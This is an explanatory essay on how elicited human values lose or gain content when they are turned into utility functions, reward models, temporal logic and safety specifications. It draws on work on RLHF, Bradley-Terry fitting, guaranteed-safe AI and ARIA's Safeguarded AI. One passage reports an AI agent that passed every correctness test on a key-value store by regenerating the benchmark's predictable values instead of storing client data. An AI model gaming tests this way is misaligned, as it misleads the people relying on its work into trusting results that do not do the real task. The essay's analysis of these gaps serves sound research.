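# What is lost when elicited human values are translated into formal specifications

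## What elicitation produces and what formal specifications require

People who design automated systems often need to find out what other people value. A hospital asks patients how an assistive robot should treat them, an AI company pays raters to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and a city council convenes residents to decide what its cameras may record. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express what they value, such as comparisons, surveys, interviews, workshops and deliberation. These procedures produce choices, rankings, sentences and votes, which many methods for building and checking automated systems cannot use directly. Those methods require a formal specification, which is a statement of wanted behaviour in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check behaviour against it or optimise for it.

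Someone therefore has to translate elicited values into formal specifications. People do this in preference learning, where algorithms infer what people want from their choices; in requirements engineering, where software engineers work out what a system is supposed to do; and in the coding of law, where programmers turn statutes into software. Much of the difficulty in all these fields arises because a formula has consequences even in situations nobody has thought about, while a person can give a perfectly good answer without settling what follows from it in such situations.

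### What people supply

The simplest output of elicitation is a pairwise choice, in which someone picks the better of two options. A ranking puts a longer list in order. Both are ordinal, meaning they show which option is better but not by how much. A rating scores each option separately, for instance four stars out of five. It looks like a measurement, but one rater's four may be another's three. Free text is whatever people say or write in their own words, often with reasons and exceptions. A judgment on a case is a verdict about one story ("the nurse should have waited"), and it leaves open which features of the story determined the verdict. A group verdict is the position that a panel, jury or electorate reaches by voting or talking, sometimes with a count of the dissenters.

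One example, invented for the purpose, will recur in later sections. A care robot finds its user on the floor, conscious. Its designers are considering three policies:

- Policy A: call for help at once.
- Policy B: ask her first, and call after four minutes unless she refuses.
- Policy C: never call without her consent.

She ranks B over C over A. When asked why, she writes, "Don't call anyone over my head unless it's serious." A panel considers the same question and votes nine to three that consent comes first unless life is at risk.

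These statements nearly agree, and a nurse who had read them would probably know what to do. But they differ if she lies there and says nothing. Under B, her favourite, the robot calls after four minutes of silence. Under the panel's rule, read strictly, it must keep waiting unless her life is at risk, because silence is not consent. Her own sentence could support either course, depending on whether calling someone after an unanswered question counts as going over her head, and whether "serious" includes harm that doesn't endanger her life, as a broken hip might suggest.

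### What formal languages take

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. In cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers also matter, so a large loss can outweigh a small gain. A reward function gives a number r at each step of the agent's behaviour, and the agent maximises the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

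Temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its basic form is linear temporal logic (LTL), and signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued signals and time bounds, so an engineer can write the four minutes of policy B into the formula. A constraint, such as policy C, is a limit that behaviour must respect however much the system could gain by crossing it. A rule with defeaters pairs a trigger with a response and states the circumstances in which the rule is switched off or its response replaced. An example is "if she has fallen, ask first, unless she has stopped breathing". Such rules can stay close to ordinary English. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method that turns engineers' goal models into rules in a language called SLEEC, partly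 so that lawyers, ethicists and doctors can review them. None of these languages can express everything that the others can, which is one reason engineers combine them.

All of these specifications require things that people seldom supply. A utility function requires complete and consistent preferences. For a finite set of options, it can represent any preference relation that is complete and transitive, as Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues note in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also puts x at least as high as z. The robot's user meets both conditions easily because she had only three policies to rank. Twenty policies would make 190 pairs, and few people would compare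 them all, or do so without a mistake. If she had chosen B over C, C over A and then A over B, her utilities would have to satisfy u(B) > u(C) > u(A) > u(B), which is impossible.

Reward functions and cardinal utilities also require magnitudes, such as how many minutes on a cold floor are as bad as one unwanted ambulance. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023, 85 of them in full. They found repeated reports that people are poor at stating their preferences explicitly or numerically, cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover all eventualities, and have trouble expressing values apart from concrete examples. These reports are researchers' complaints, sorted by a single reader, and the review does not measure the weaknesses they describe. But the complaints are consistent,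 and McKinlay and colleagues found no work explicitly aimed at making such expression easier.

Temporal logic, constraints and rules rely on predicates, which are properties that either hold or do not hold at any given moment. The robot therefore needs a test for "refuses", which must determine whether a groan counts, and a test for "serious". "Serious" has what legal philosophers call open texture, meaning that its ordinary sense does not settle in advance how it applies to new cases. A programmer who writes the test as "heart rate above 120" decides how it applies on behalf of the person who used the word.

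A specification also has to cover situations nobody mentioned, because the robot will do something in each of them, even if it only stands still. She might refuse help and a minute later stop answering. She might say "not an ambulance, ring my daughter", which is neither plain consent nor plain refusal. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that however diligently people list cases, gaps will remain. Part of what people want is tacit, so they recognise a violation more readily than they can state the rule. They also revise their wishes when they see a system at work, and there are too many situations to go through. A model trained to predict people's judgments has the same problem, since it could match every past judgment and still go wrong on the next case.

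In Krentsel and colleagues' main example, someone asked an AI agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. It did this by exploiting the benchmark's predictable values, regenerating them on the fly instead of storing them. The written requirements did not include a requirement to store what clients provide, and the researchers admit that they had not thought to state it either.

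### Lost content and added content

Lost content is one of two kinds of damage that translation can do. It is something the person expressed that the formal object cannot represent, so different meanings end up as the same formula or number. Suppose two users both rank B over C over A, one because she dreads strangers in the house and the other because she cannot bear having decisions made for her. Their utility functions are identical. If the designers later add a fourth policy, under which the robot rings the user's daughter at once, the first woman may well like it and the second will probably hate it, but the designers could not predict this difference from the utility functions.

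Added content is anything in the formal object that nobody expressed. It comes from the translator or from the assumptions of the method. If the ranking is written as u(B) = 2, u(C) = 1, u(A) = 0, a program that treats the numbers as cardinal will treat the step from A to C as exactly as large as the step from C to B, although she never said so. The heart-rate test for "serious" both loses and adds content. It excludes a broken hip with a steady pulse, which she may well have meant to include, and it includes a pulse that races from fright, which she may not have meant to include.

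A number can easily take on a meaning that no participant gave it. *HM-Req* (2026), for example, presents a framework for writing the requirements of systems that monitor people. In workshops, stakeholders attach a value to each requirement from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 56, such as freedom or authority, and briefly state why they chose it. The framework then measures the straight-line distance between each pair of values on a two-dimensional map and rescales it to run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (maximum conflict). In one worked example, a shop-floor worker and a manager come out at 0.55. Neither of them stated a degree of conflict. The figure comes from the map, and it would be the same if both had given entirely different reasons for their choices. It may be useful for starting a conversation between the two, and the framework does keep their statements on record, but nothing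 they said supports treating the figure as a measurement of how far they disagree.

Some added content is unavoidable, and it is not always a fault. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. Whoever writes a formal condition on the output has to choose one, and this raises a question the speaker had not noticed. Only the speaker can say whether the choice is right. The harm therefore comes mostly from additions that nobody checks with the speaker, and the heart-rate threshold inside a care robot is likely to be one of them.

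### Guarantees that rest on a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a family of approaches meant to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, arguing that testing alone can miss serious failures. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, the certificate is a proof; otherwise, it is a bound on the probability of failure.

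The guarantee depends on both the world model and the specification, and errors in the two have different effects. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, that is about 90 per cent. This bound does not account for errors in the specification. A verifier could correctly prove that the care robot never calls for help against its user's wishes unless her heart rate exceeds 120, and the proof would still be valid if she broke her hip and the robot did not call because her heart rate was below 120. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, which protects against one bad formula but not against an omission that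 all the candidates share.

The paper acknowledges that the specification is hard to write. One of its examples is a household robot whose specification, given in plain English, includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Elsewhere the paper calls harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. Engineers can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. The paper replies to sceptics that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should pursue, so the difficulty is not peculiar to its own. It adds that better AI will help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. The comparison with other approaches is fair, but it does not help the robot's user, and even with better AI someone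 still has to say which candidate she meant.

The point becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) recalls that verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which had 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He argues that AI will soon do most of this work, and that the challenge will then be to define the specification correctly. He grants that subtleties might get lost between natural and formal language, but thinks the risk is manageable. Krentsel and colleagues are more concerned. They argue that a sound proof closes only the gap between the program and its stated requirements. It leaves open the gap between the requirements and what people want, and the gap between the model and the world. In an open, changing world, they hold, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.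 Part of the disagreement is about whose wishes are at issue. Kleppmann has in mind programmers, who can read a specification and object to it, whereas the woman on the floor will never see the specification of her wishes.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backed it with £59 million and appointed Dalrymple to direct it. On 15 October 2024 ARIA called for proposals on what it termed sociotechnical integration. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million, just under 6 per cent of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences, for up to 18 months.

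In the call, ARIA treated the origin of specifications as a research problem with qualitative and quantitative sides. For the first, it wanted tools that would let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. For the second, it wanted bargaining methods for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances, for example ways to combine "reach-avoid" specifications (get to these states, stay out of those) into one function that scores whole courses of behaviour. ARIA also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use to plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths they cause. Such a curve can record that people would tolerate one death a year but not a hundred deaths in a single accident once a century, though very few members of a panel could produce the necessary numbers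 unaided.

A year later the programme changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said it would no longer fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the work. He explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and that general models would probably soon acquire the needed abilities anyway. The programme would instead put its effort into a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, turned its demonstrations towards cybersecurity, and replaced Dalrymple with Nora Ammann as programme director. The stated reasons concern speed and urgency, but a side effect is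 that the first demonstrations are in an area where elicitation is easiest, because the people who depend on a firewall rarely disagree about whether it should keep intruders out.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, still addresses whose values go into a specification. Ammann reports moving £18 million from training specialised models to the toolkit. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans will have to understand and audit. She wants tools that help stakeholders articulate their goals when the relevant knowledge is tacit, partial or spread over several parties, and tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. She gives preference elicitation and aggregation its own heading because she holds that every specification embodies choices about acceptable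 risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences. She asks for processes of deliberation and for bargaining methods that still work when information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete. Dong and colleagues work on a neighbouring problem, how to derive a society's consent to an option from its members' attitudes. Ammann defines success as specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

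## Turning one person's rankings into a utility function

The care robot's user ranked policy B (ask first, and call after four minutes unless she refuses) over C (never call without her consent) over A (call at once). The designers can turn that ranking into a utility function by assigning any three numbers that decrease from B to C to A. For example, they could use (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0).

This freedom matters only when the designers cannot just install her favourite. Suppose B still has a fault that makes it behave exactly like A on half of the robots, and nobody can tell in advance which half. C works on all of them. The designers must then choose between C for certain and an even chance of B or A. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Both sets of numbers give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, so the gamble's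 expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A person whose utility for C is 0.9 should get C, and a person whose utility for C is 0.1 should get the gamble. Both gave the same ranking, so a designer who has only the ranking cannot tell which of them he is dealing with.

A system that acts under uncertainty has to average utilities, but averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the utilities are only ordinal, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing the order of the outcomes, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 to 3.

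### Cardinal utility from lotteries

The classic remedy is to ask about gambles. Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on the idea in the 1940s. We set u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 0, then offer the user a choice between C for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and A otherwise. We vary p until she has no preference. If she has no preference at p = 0.9, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.9, so C must have the same utility. If she has no preference at p = 0.1, she considers C barely better than A, since a small chance of B is enough to make up the difference.

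The theorem gives the conditions under which this works for every option at once. Her preferences must be complete and transitive, as before, but now over lotteries as well as plain options. They must be continuous, which means that if she prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good to her as y. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers x to y, she also prefers a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of x to the same lottery with y in place of x. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are also all that distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit. The designers could rescale (1, 0.9, 0) to (101, 91, 1) and still keep the new information, which is that the step from A to C is nine times the step from C to B.

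The number still measures something narrower than how much she likes C. One woman who settles on 0.9 may think C nearly as good as B, while another may find C middling but hate a gamble that could bring strangers through her front door. Both would have the same utility function, which doesn't record the reason for their answer. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing lottery utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". A designer who only wants to know which gambles she would accept can ignore the warning. If he treats 0.9 as a measure of how satisfied she will be with C, he is making an assumption that her answer doesn't support.

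### The Bradley-Terry model

Chatbot developers seldom ask anyone about lotteries. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program fits a reward model to their picks, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high rewards. That training has to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another, so it needs magnitudes, and most developers get them from the Bradley-Terry model. The model assumes that every answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a rater picking y over y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

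P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

With no gap, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1.1 raises it to 75 per cent, 2.2 to 90 per cent, and 4.6 to 99 per cent.

The program fits the scores by maximum likelihood. It adjusts them to maximize the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the raters' picks. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, a standard statistical technique, and calls the resulting reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

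All the cardinal information therefore comes from inconsistency. If a rater picks one answer over another nine times in ten, the model gives that pair exactly twice the gap of a pair on which she picks the same way three times in four. The robot's user was consistent, putting B over C, C over A and B over A. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gaps widen, so no best-fitting set of scores exists. Programmers usually deal with this by penalising large scores. If the penalty is on the squares of the scores, the fit puts C exactly halfway between B and A, because nothing in the data or the penalty favours either side. Rescaled, her utilities for B, C and A become (1, 0.5, 0), with the 0.5 coming from the penalty rather than her choices.

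Real reward models have more information to work with, because one neural network scores many thousands of answers and can apply what it learns from one comparison to others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation to learn how strong a preference is, since a single choice shows only which answer the person prefers.

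The formula also restricts which patterns of choice are possible. If the user picked B over C with odds of three to one, and C over A with odds of three to one, she would have to pick B over A with odds of nine to one. People's actual choices may not fit this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when they don't, the fit settles, with enough data, on the Bradley-Terry pattern closest to people's real choice probabilities. Closeness is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often each pair was compared. A developer who shows raters a different mix of pairs can therefore get different scores even if no rater's preferences have changed.

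### A spelling mistake and a medical error

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use two imagined cases to test the link between how often raters prefer an answer and how strongly they prefer it. In one, the two answers differ only in that the worse one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, the better answer gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would pick the better answer nearly every time in both cases. If they pick it 99 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6 in both. The frequency shows how easy it is to see which answer is better, and even an obvious improvement can be unimportant.

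Whitfill and Slocum also prove that an algorithm that uses only a developer's pairwise comparisons cannot always return the chatbot the developer wants. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts, and the first is better on prompt 1 while the second is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different chatbots. Because their comparisons are identical, the algorithm must return the same chatbot to both, and one of them gets the wrong one. More data would not help, because their comparisons would still be identical. The proof uses two developers, but the theorem is about a single developer whose comparisons fit two different sets of priorities.

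The theorem assumes comparisons without noise, so on its own it does not refute the Bradley-Terry model, which uses noise to estimate how strongly one answer is preferred to another. Whitfill and Slocum object to that method separately, partly through the spelling example. They also argue that real datasets usually compare any two answers only once, which is not enough to estimate how often one would be chosen over the other.

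Five labellers then reported the strength of their preferences directly. They looked at more than 25,000 pairs of answers, from conversations released by Anthropic and the rating site Chatbot Arena, and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They reported, anecdotally, that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer per item than simply picking the better answer. In one pair with a high value, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In one with a low value, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

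To see whether ordinary comparisons already contained this information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the picks and another on the stated amounts, and checked how well each predicted the amounts for held-out pairs. The second model's mean squared error was 55.92 per cent lower. The test somewhat favours that model, because only it was trained to predict amounts of money, but a gap this large would be surprising if the amounts were mostly noise. They also argue that the amounts do not follow the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry implies. This argument is weaker, because Bradley-Terry applies that curve to the noise within one comparison and does not predict how important improvements are across thousands of different pairs.

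Their training experiments compare direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a cardinal version that uses the amounts. In the most direct and smallest test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the cardinal version favoured the model they preferred 90 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the cardinal version was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. A second experiment used an existing reward model in place of the human, so that the true utilities were known exactly, and the cardinal version reached a mean reward 50 per cent higher than DPO.

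The third experiment used the real amounts to train a chatbot based on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the gains were modest. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6 per cent against 51.1). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the amounts, the cardinal version led by 56.7 per cent to 52.8, but on pairs that differed only in style, DPO led by 66.7 per cent to 55.6. We would hope to see this pattern if the amounts shift effort from style to substance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of contests against GPT-4, the cardinal version won 5.9 per cent and DPO 3.8 per cent, a large relative difference between two very low scores.

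### Unlimited comparisons

The lost magnitudes may matter in practice, and collecting more comparisons may not make up for them. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) calculates how large the effect can be. It starts from a simplified picture of post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a chatbot that has already learned from a mass of text. In this picture, the chatbot has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and post-training only changes which strategy it uses for which queries. There are far more possible queries than strategies, and the chatbot cannot always recognise which strategy suits a query, so it has to handle many different queries in the same way.

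Their smallest example has three queries, three strategies and a chatbot that must use the same strategy for every query. The table fills in this example with numbers that meet their conditions. Under a voting rule called the Borda count, a strategy earns two points for each query on which it ranks first and one point for each on which it ranks second. Earlier research had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule.

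| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

RLHF picks X, although Z is better overall. Z is a close second on every query, but the rankings record only that it is second. The Borda count is only part of the problem, because the rankings would be the same if Z's utility were 0.1 on every query. Z's total would then be 0.3, and X would be the right choice. The same problem arose with the robot user's 0.9 and 0.1, but here it is spread over three queries.

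Zhao and colleagues then prove that for any chatbot of this kind and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is a utility function under which the best achievable chatbot is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With a hundred times as many strategies, the lower bound on this factor is ten times as large. The result holds even when the comparisons are free of error, unlimited in number and available on request during training. Social-choice theorists call this factor distortion and usually apply it to elections, where voters disagree. Here the queries take the place of voters, so the loss can arise even if every rater has the same preferences.

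The proof describes a worst case and doesn't show that real users have the awkward utilities it constructs. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem may also arise in practice. For each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, they found two correct answers, one of which backtracked to check or revise its steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is sensible on a question the chatbot gets right anyway. But backtracking may be like Z, a little worse on most questions and much better on the few where the first attempt goes wrong. A test with human raters would be more convincing.

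### Which reward functions remain indistinguishable

If people chose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, enough of their choices would reveal the gaps in utility between options after all. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each kind of data it considers, which reward functions would produce exactly the same data even in unlimited supply. If there is more than one, the reward function is only partially identifiable, and the choice among them has to be based on something other than the data.

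Suppose people compare short stretches of a robot's behaviour, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise. Unlimited data then determine the reward of every possible step. If people compare only complete courses of behaviour, from the robot's starting point onwards, the data determine less. They don't constrain the rewards of steps the robot can never reach, and they can't be used to detect potential shaping, which gives the robot a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the robot leaves. If the shaping treats all starting points the same, it changes the total reward of every complete course by the same amount, so no comparison changes.

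If people compare short stretches of behaviour and never make a mistake, their comparisons determine much less about the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes an error-free comparison. In some environments, neither does any order-preserving change to the rewards of individual steps that keeps zero at zero. Raters who err in the right way are therefore more informative than perfect ones, because the pattern of their errors reveals how much the rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on infinite data. Even without errors, choices between lotteries over complete courses of behaviour determine the reward up to shaping, positive rescaling and unreachable steps, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applied to sequences of actions.

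Zhao and colleagues show that a small change to the model is enough to lose the favourable case. In a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Unlimited noisy choices then reveal the ratio between the utilities of two answers to the same query. But multiplying all the utilities on that query by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, so the choices contain no information about how much the query matters compared with others. In this version, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. To know which version describes a given rater, a developer would need to know how her errors vary with the strength of her preferences, and the comparisons alone do not establish that.

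Some ambiguity is harmless. A designer who wants only the best policy for the environment where people gave their judgments can use any reward function that yields that policy, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for this. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they give only an order, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Moving to a new environment is riskier, especially if the reward was learned by watching an expert. An expert's behaviour can determine only the average reward over an action's possible results, so if the odds of those results are different in the new environment, the learned reward may rank actions there in almost any way.

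### Asking for magnitudes

Developers can also ask people how much better one option is than another, and they may not have to ask often. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, regardless of the number of strategies, if people answer a few of these cardinal questions in addition to giving their rankings. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

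*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) observes that more and more datasets record grades of preference strength, but that developers mostly use them in improvised ways, such as adding a fixed margin for a stronger grade. The paper replaces these methods with a statistical model of ordered categories, which predicts the grade of held-out comparisons to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times, on the assumption that a given rater decides faster when her preference is stronger. In tests with simulated choices and response times, their method matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But grades and response times are themselves ordinal. A rater who ticks "much better" has not said how many cases of "slightly better" it is worth, so the distances between levels of preference still have to come from the model.

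Whitfill and Slocum chose money because it has a natural unit. They prove that with complete data on willingness to pay, their method always finds the best chatbot. The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, so each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller however much she has already spent. That assumption is reasonable when the labeller is paying a few cents for better prose, but less reasonable for the robot's user if she lives on a small pension. Suppose the user would pay £10 for one improvement and £100 for another. If the £100 would have to come out of her rent money, the second improvement may be worth far more than ten times the first to her. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) runs into the same problem with the payment people would accept to switch from their chosen option to the other one. When the payment is in money, the results depend on how the value of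 each extra dollar changes as the sums grow.

The labellers also only stated amounts and did not have to pay them. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Participants talked to four AI assistants and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then drew one assistant at random. If the bid at least matched the cost of providing the service, the participant bought the subscription at that cost. Otherwise, there was no sale. Since the bid could not affect the price, nobody could gain by bidding above or below what the subscription was worth to them. This suits subscriptions, which the researchers could actually sell, but it is hard to see how it could work for a frail woman's preferred ambulance policy, which someone would have to sell to her, or withhold if she bid too little.

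Different cardinal methods can also give conflicting results. Since the 1970s, experimenters have found that people often choose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, warn that even people with stable preferences can produce this mismatch if their choices and their prices are noisy in different ways. When they looked only at the overall proportions preferring the safer bet, 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments they examined were consistent with stable preferences. When they linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings of the data, though that test also assumes that preferences and noise are normally distributed. The deviations went in both directions about equally often, so adjusting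 all prices the same way would not correct them.

Health economists have the longest experience with this problem, because they need a number between 0 (dead) and 1 (full health) for each state of health to compare treatments. One of their methods, the standard gamble, uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery. The respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The value of the state is the p at which she is indifferent. The other common method, time trade-off, avoids probabilities. She chooses between, say, ten years in the state and a shorter time in full health, and if she is indifferent at seven years, the value is 0.7.

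Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, put both sets of questions to the same 97 students about the same three health states. The average values were 0.665 by time trade-off and 0.75 by standard gamble for the mildest state, 0.605 and 0.706 for the next, and 0.39 and 0.518 for the worst. The same preferences can produce different values because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which affects both methods. They also misjudge probabilities, which distorts the gamble, and don't value every future year equally, which distorts the trade-off. Lipman and colleagues measured these tendencies in each student and corrected for them, after which the differences between the methods were no longer significant. But the correction worked only when they let each student's curves take any shape, and gaps of about 0.1 remained when they used standard formulas for the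 curves. The successful correction also lowered the mildest state's value to about 0.5, whereas the official Dutch value is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues attribute this discrepancy partly to their young, healthy sample.

Even a single method can give more than one answer. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that time trade-off requires the value of a state to be independent of how long it lasts. *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) checked this with 101 members of the British public, who valued three degrees of arthritis over ten years and over roughly the rest of their expected lives, in random order. For severe arthritis, the average by time trade-off was 0.39 over ten years and 0.33 over the longer period, and by standard gamble 0.44 and 0.36.

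Differences of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a planner has to choose between leaving a patient in the worst of Lipman and colleagues' three states and operating, with an even chance of full health or death and so an expected utility of 0.5. The planner should operate if the state is valued at 0.39, the average from time trade-off, but not if it is valued at 0.518, the average from the standard gamble.

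## Combining many people's rankings into one objective or one set of limits

So far the designers have had one user to satisfy. Suppose every robot will ship with the same policy, so they now ask a hundred people to choose between just two policies, A (call at once) and C (never call without the user's consent). Sixty people slightly prefer C, which is better for each of them by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The other forty dread lying on the floor unable to answer, and A is better for each of them by 0.9. On average, A is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. A designer who wants the highest average utility should therefore install A, while one who follows the majority should install C. Taking the average assumes that 0.1 on one person's scale matters as much as 0.1 on another's, but none of the hundred people said that it does.

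### Fitting one model to a crowd

Chatbot developers usually pool their raters' choices and fit one Bradley-Terry model to them, as if a single person had made every choice. How this affects the sixty and the forty depends on how noisy their choices are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own utilities, but with the utility gap between two options multiplied by a number β, which is the same for everyone. They call β the temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less noise. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, calls it an inverse temperature.

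At a temperature of 5, each of the sixty picks C about 62 per cent of the time, and each of the forty picks it about 1 per cent of the time. C wins about 38 per cent of all comparisons, and the fitted model correctly gives A the higher score. At a temperature of 50, the sixty pick C more than 99 per cent of the time and the forty almost never do. C then wins about 60 per cent of comparisons, and the model wrongly gives C the higher score. The model switches from A to C at a temperature of about 16.

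People's utilities are the same in both cases. They choose more accurately in the second, yet the pooled result is worse. At the lower temperature, the sixty care so little that their choices nearly cancel out, while the forty choose A almost every time, so the totals reflect how strongly each side feels. At the higher temperature, everyone chooses consistently, so the fit amounts to a head count. As with a single rater, the noise carried the information about intensity. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting because they regard the minority's choices as noise. This reduction also discards the margins.

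The good result at a temperature of 5 also depends on everyone's choices being equally noisy. Suppose the sixty felt as strongly as the forty but were tired and clicked carelessly. They might still pick C 62 per cent of the time, and the model would treat them as nearly indifferent.

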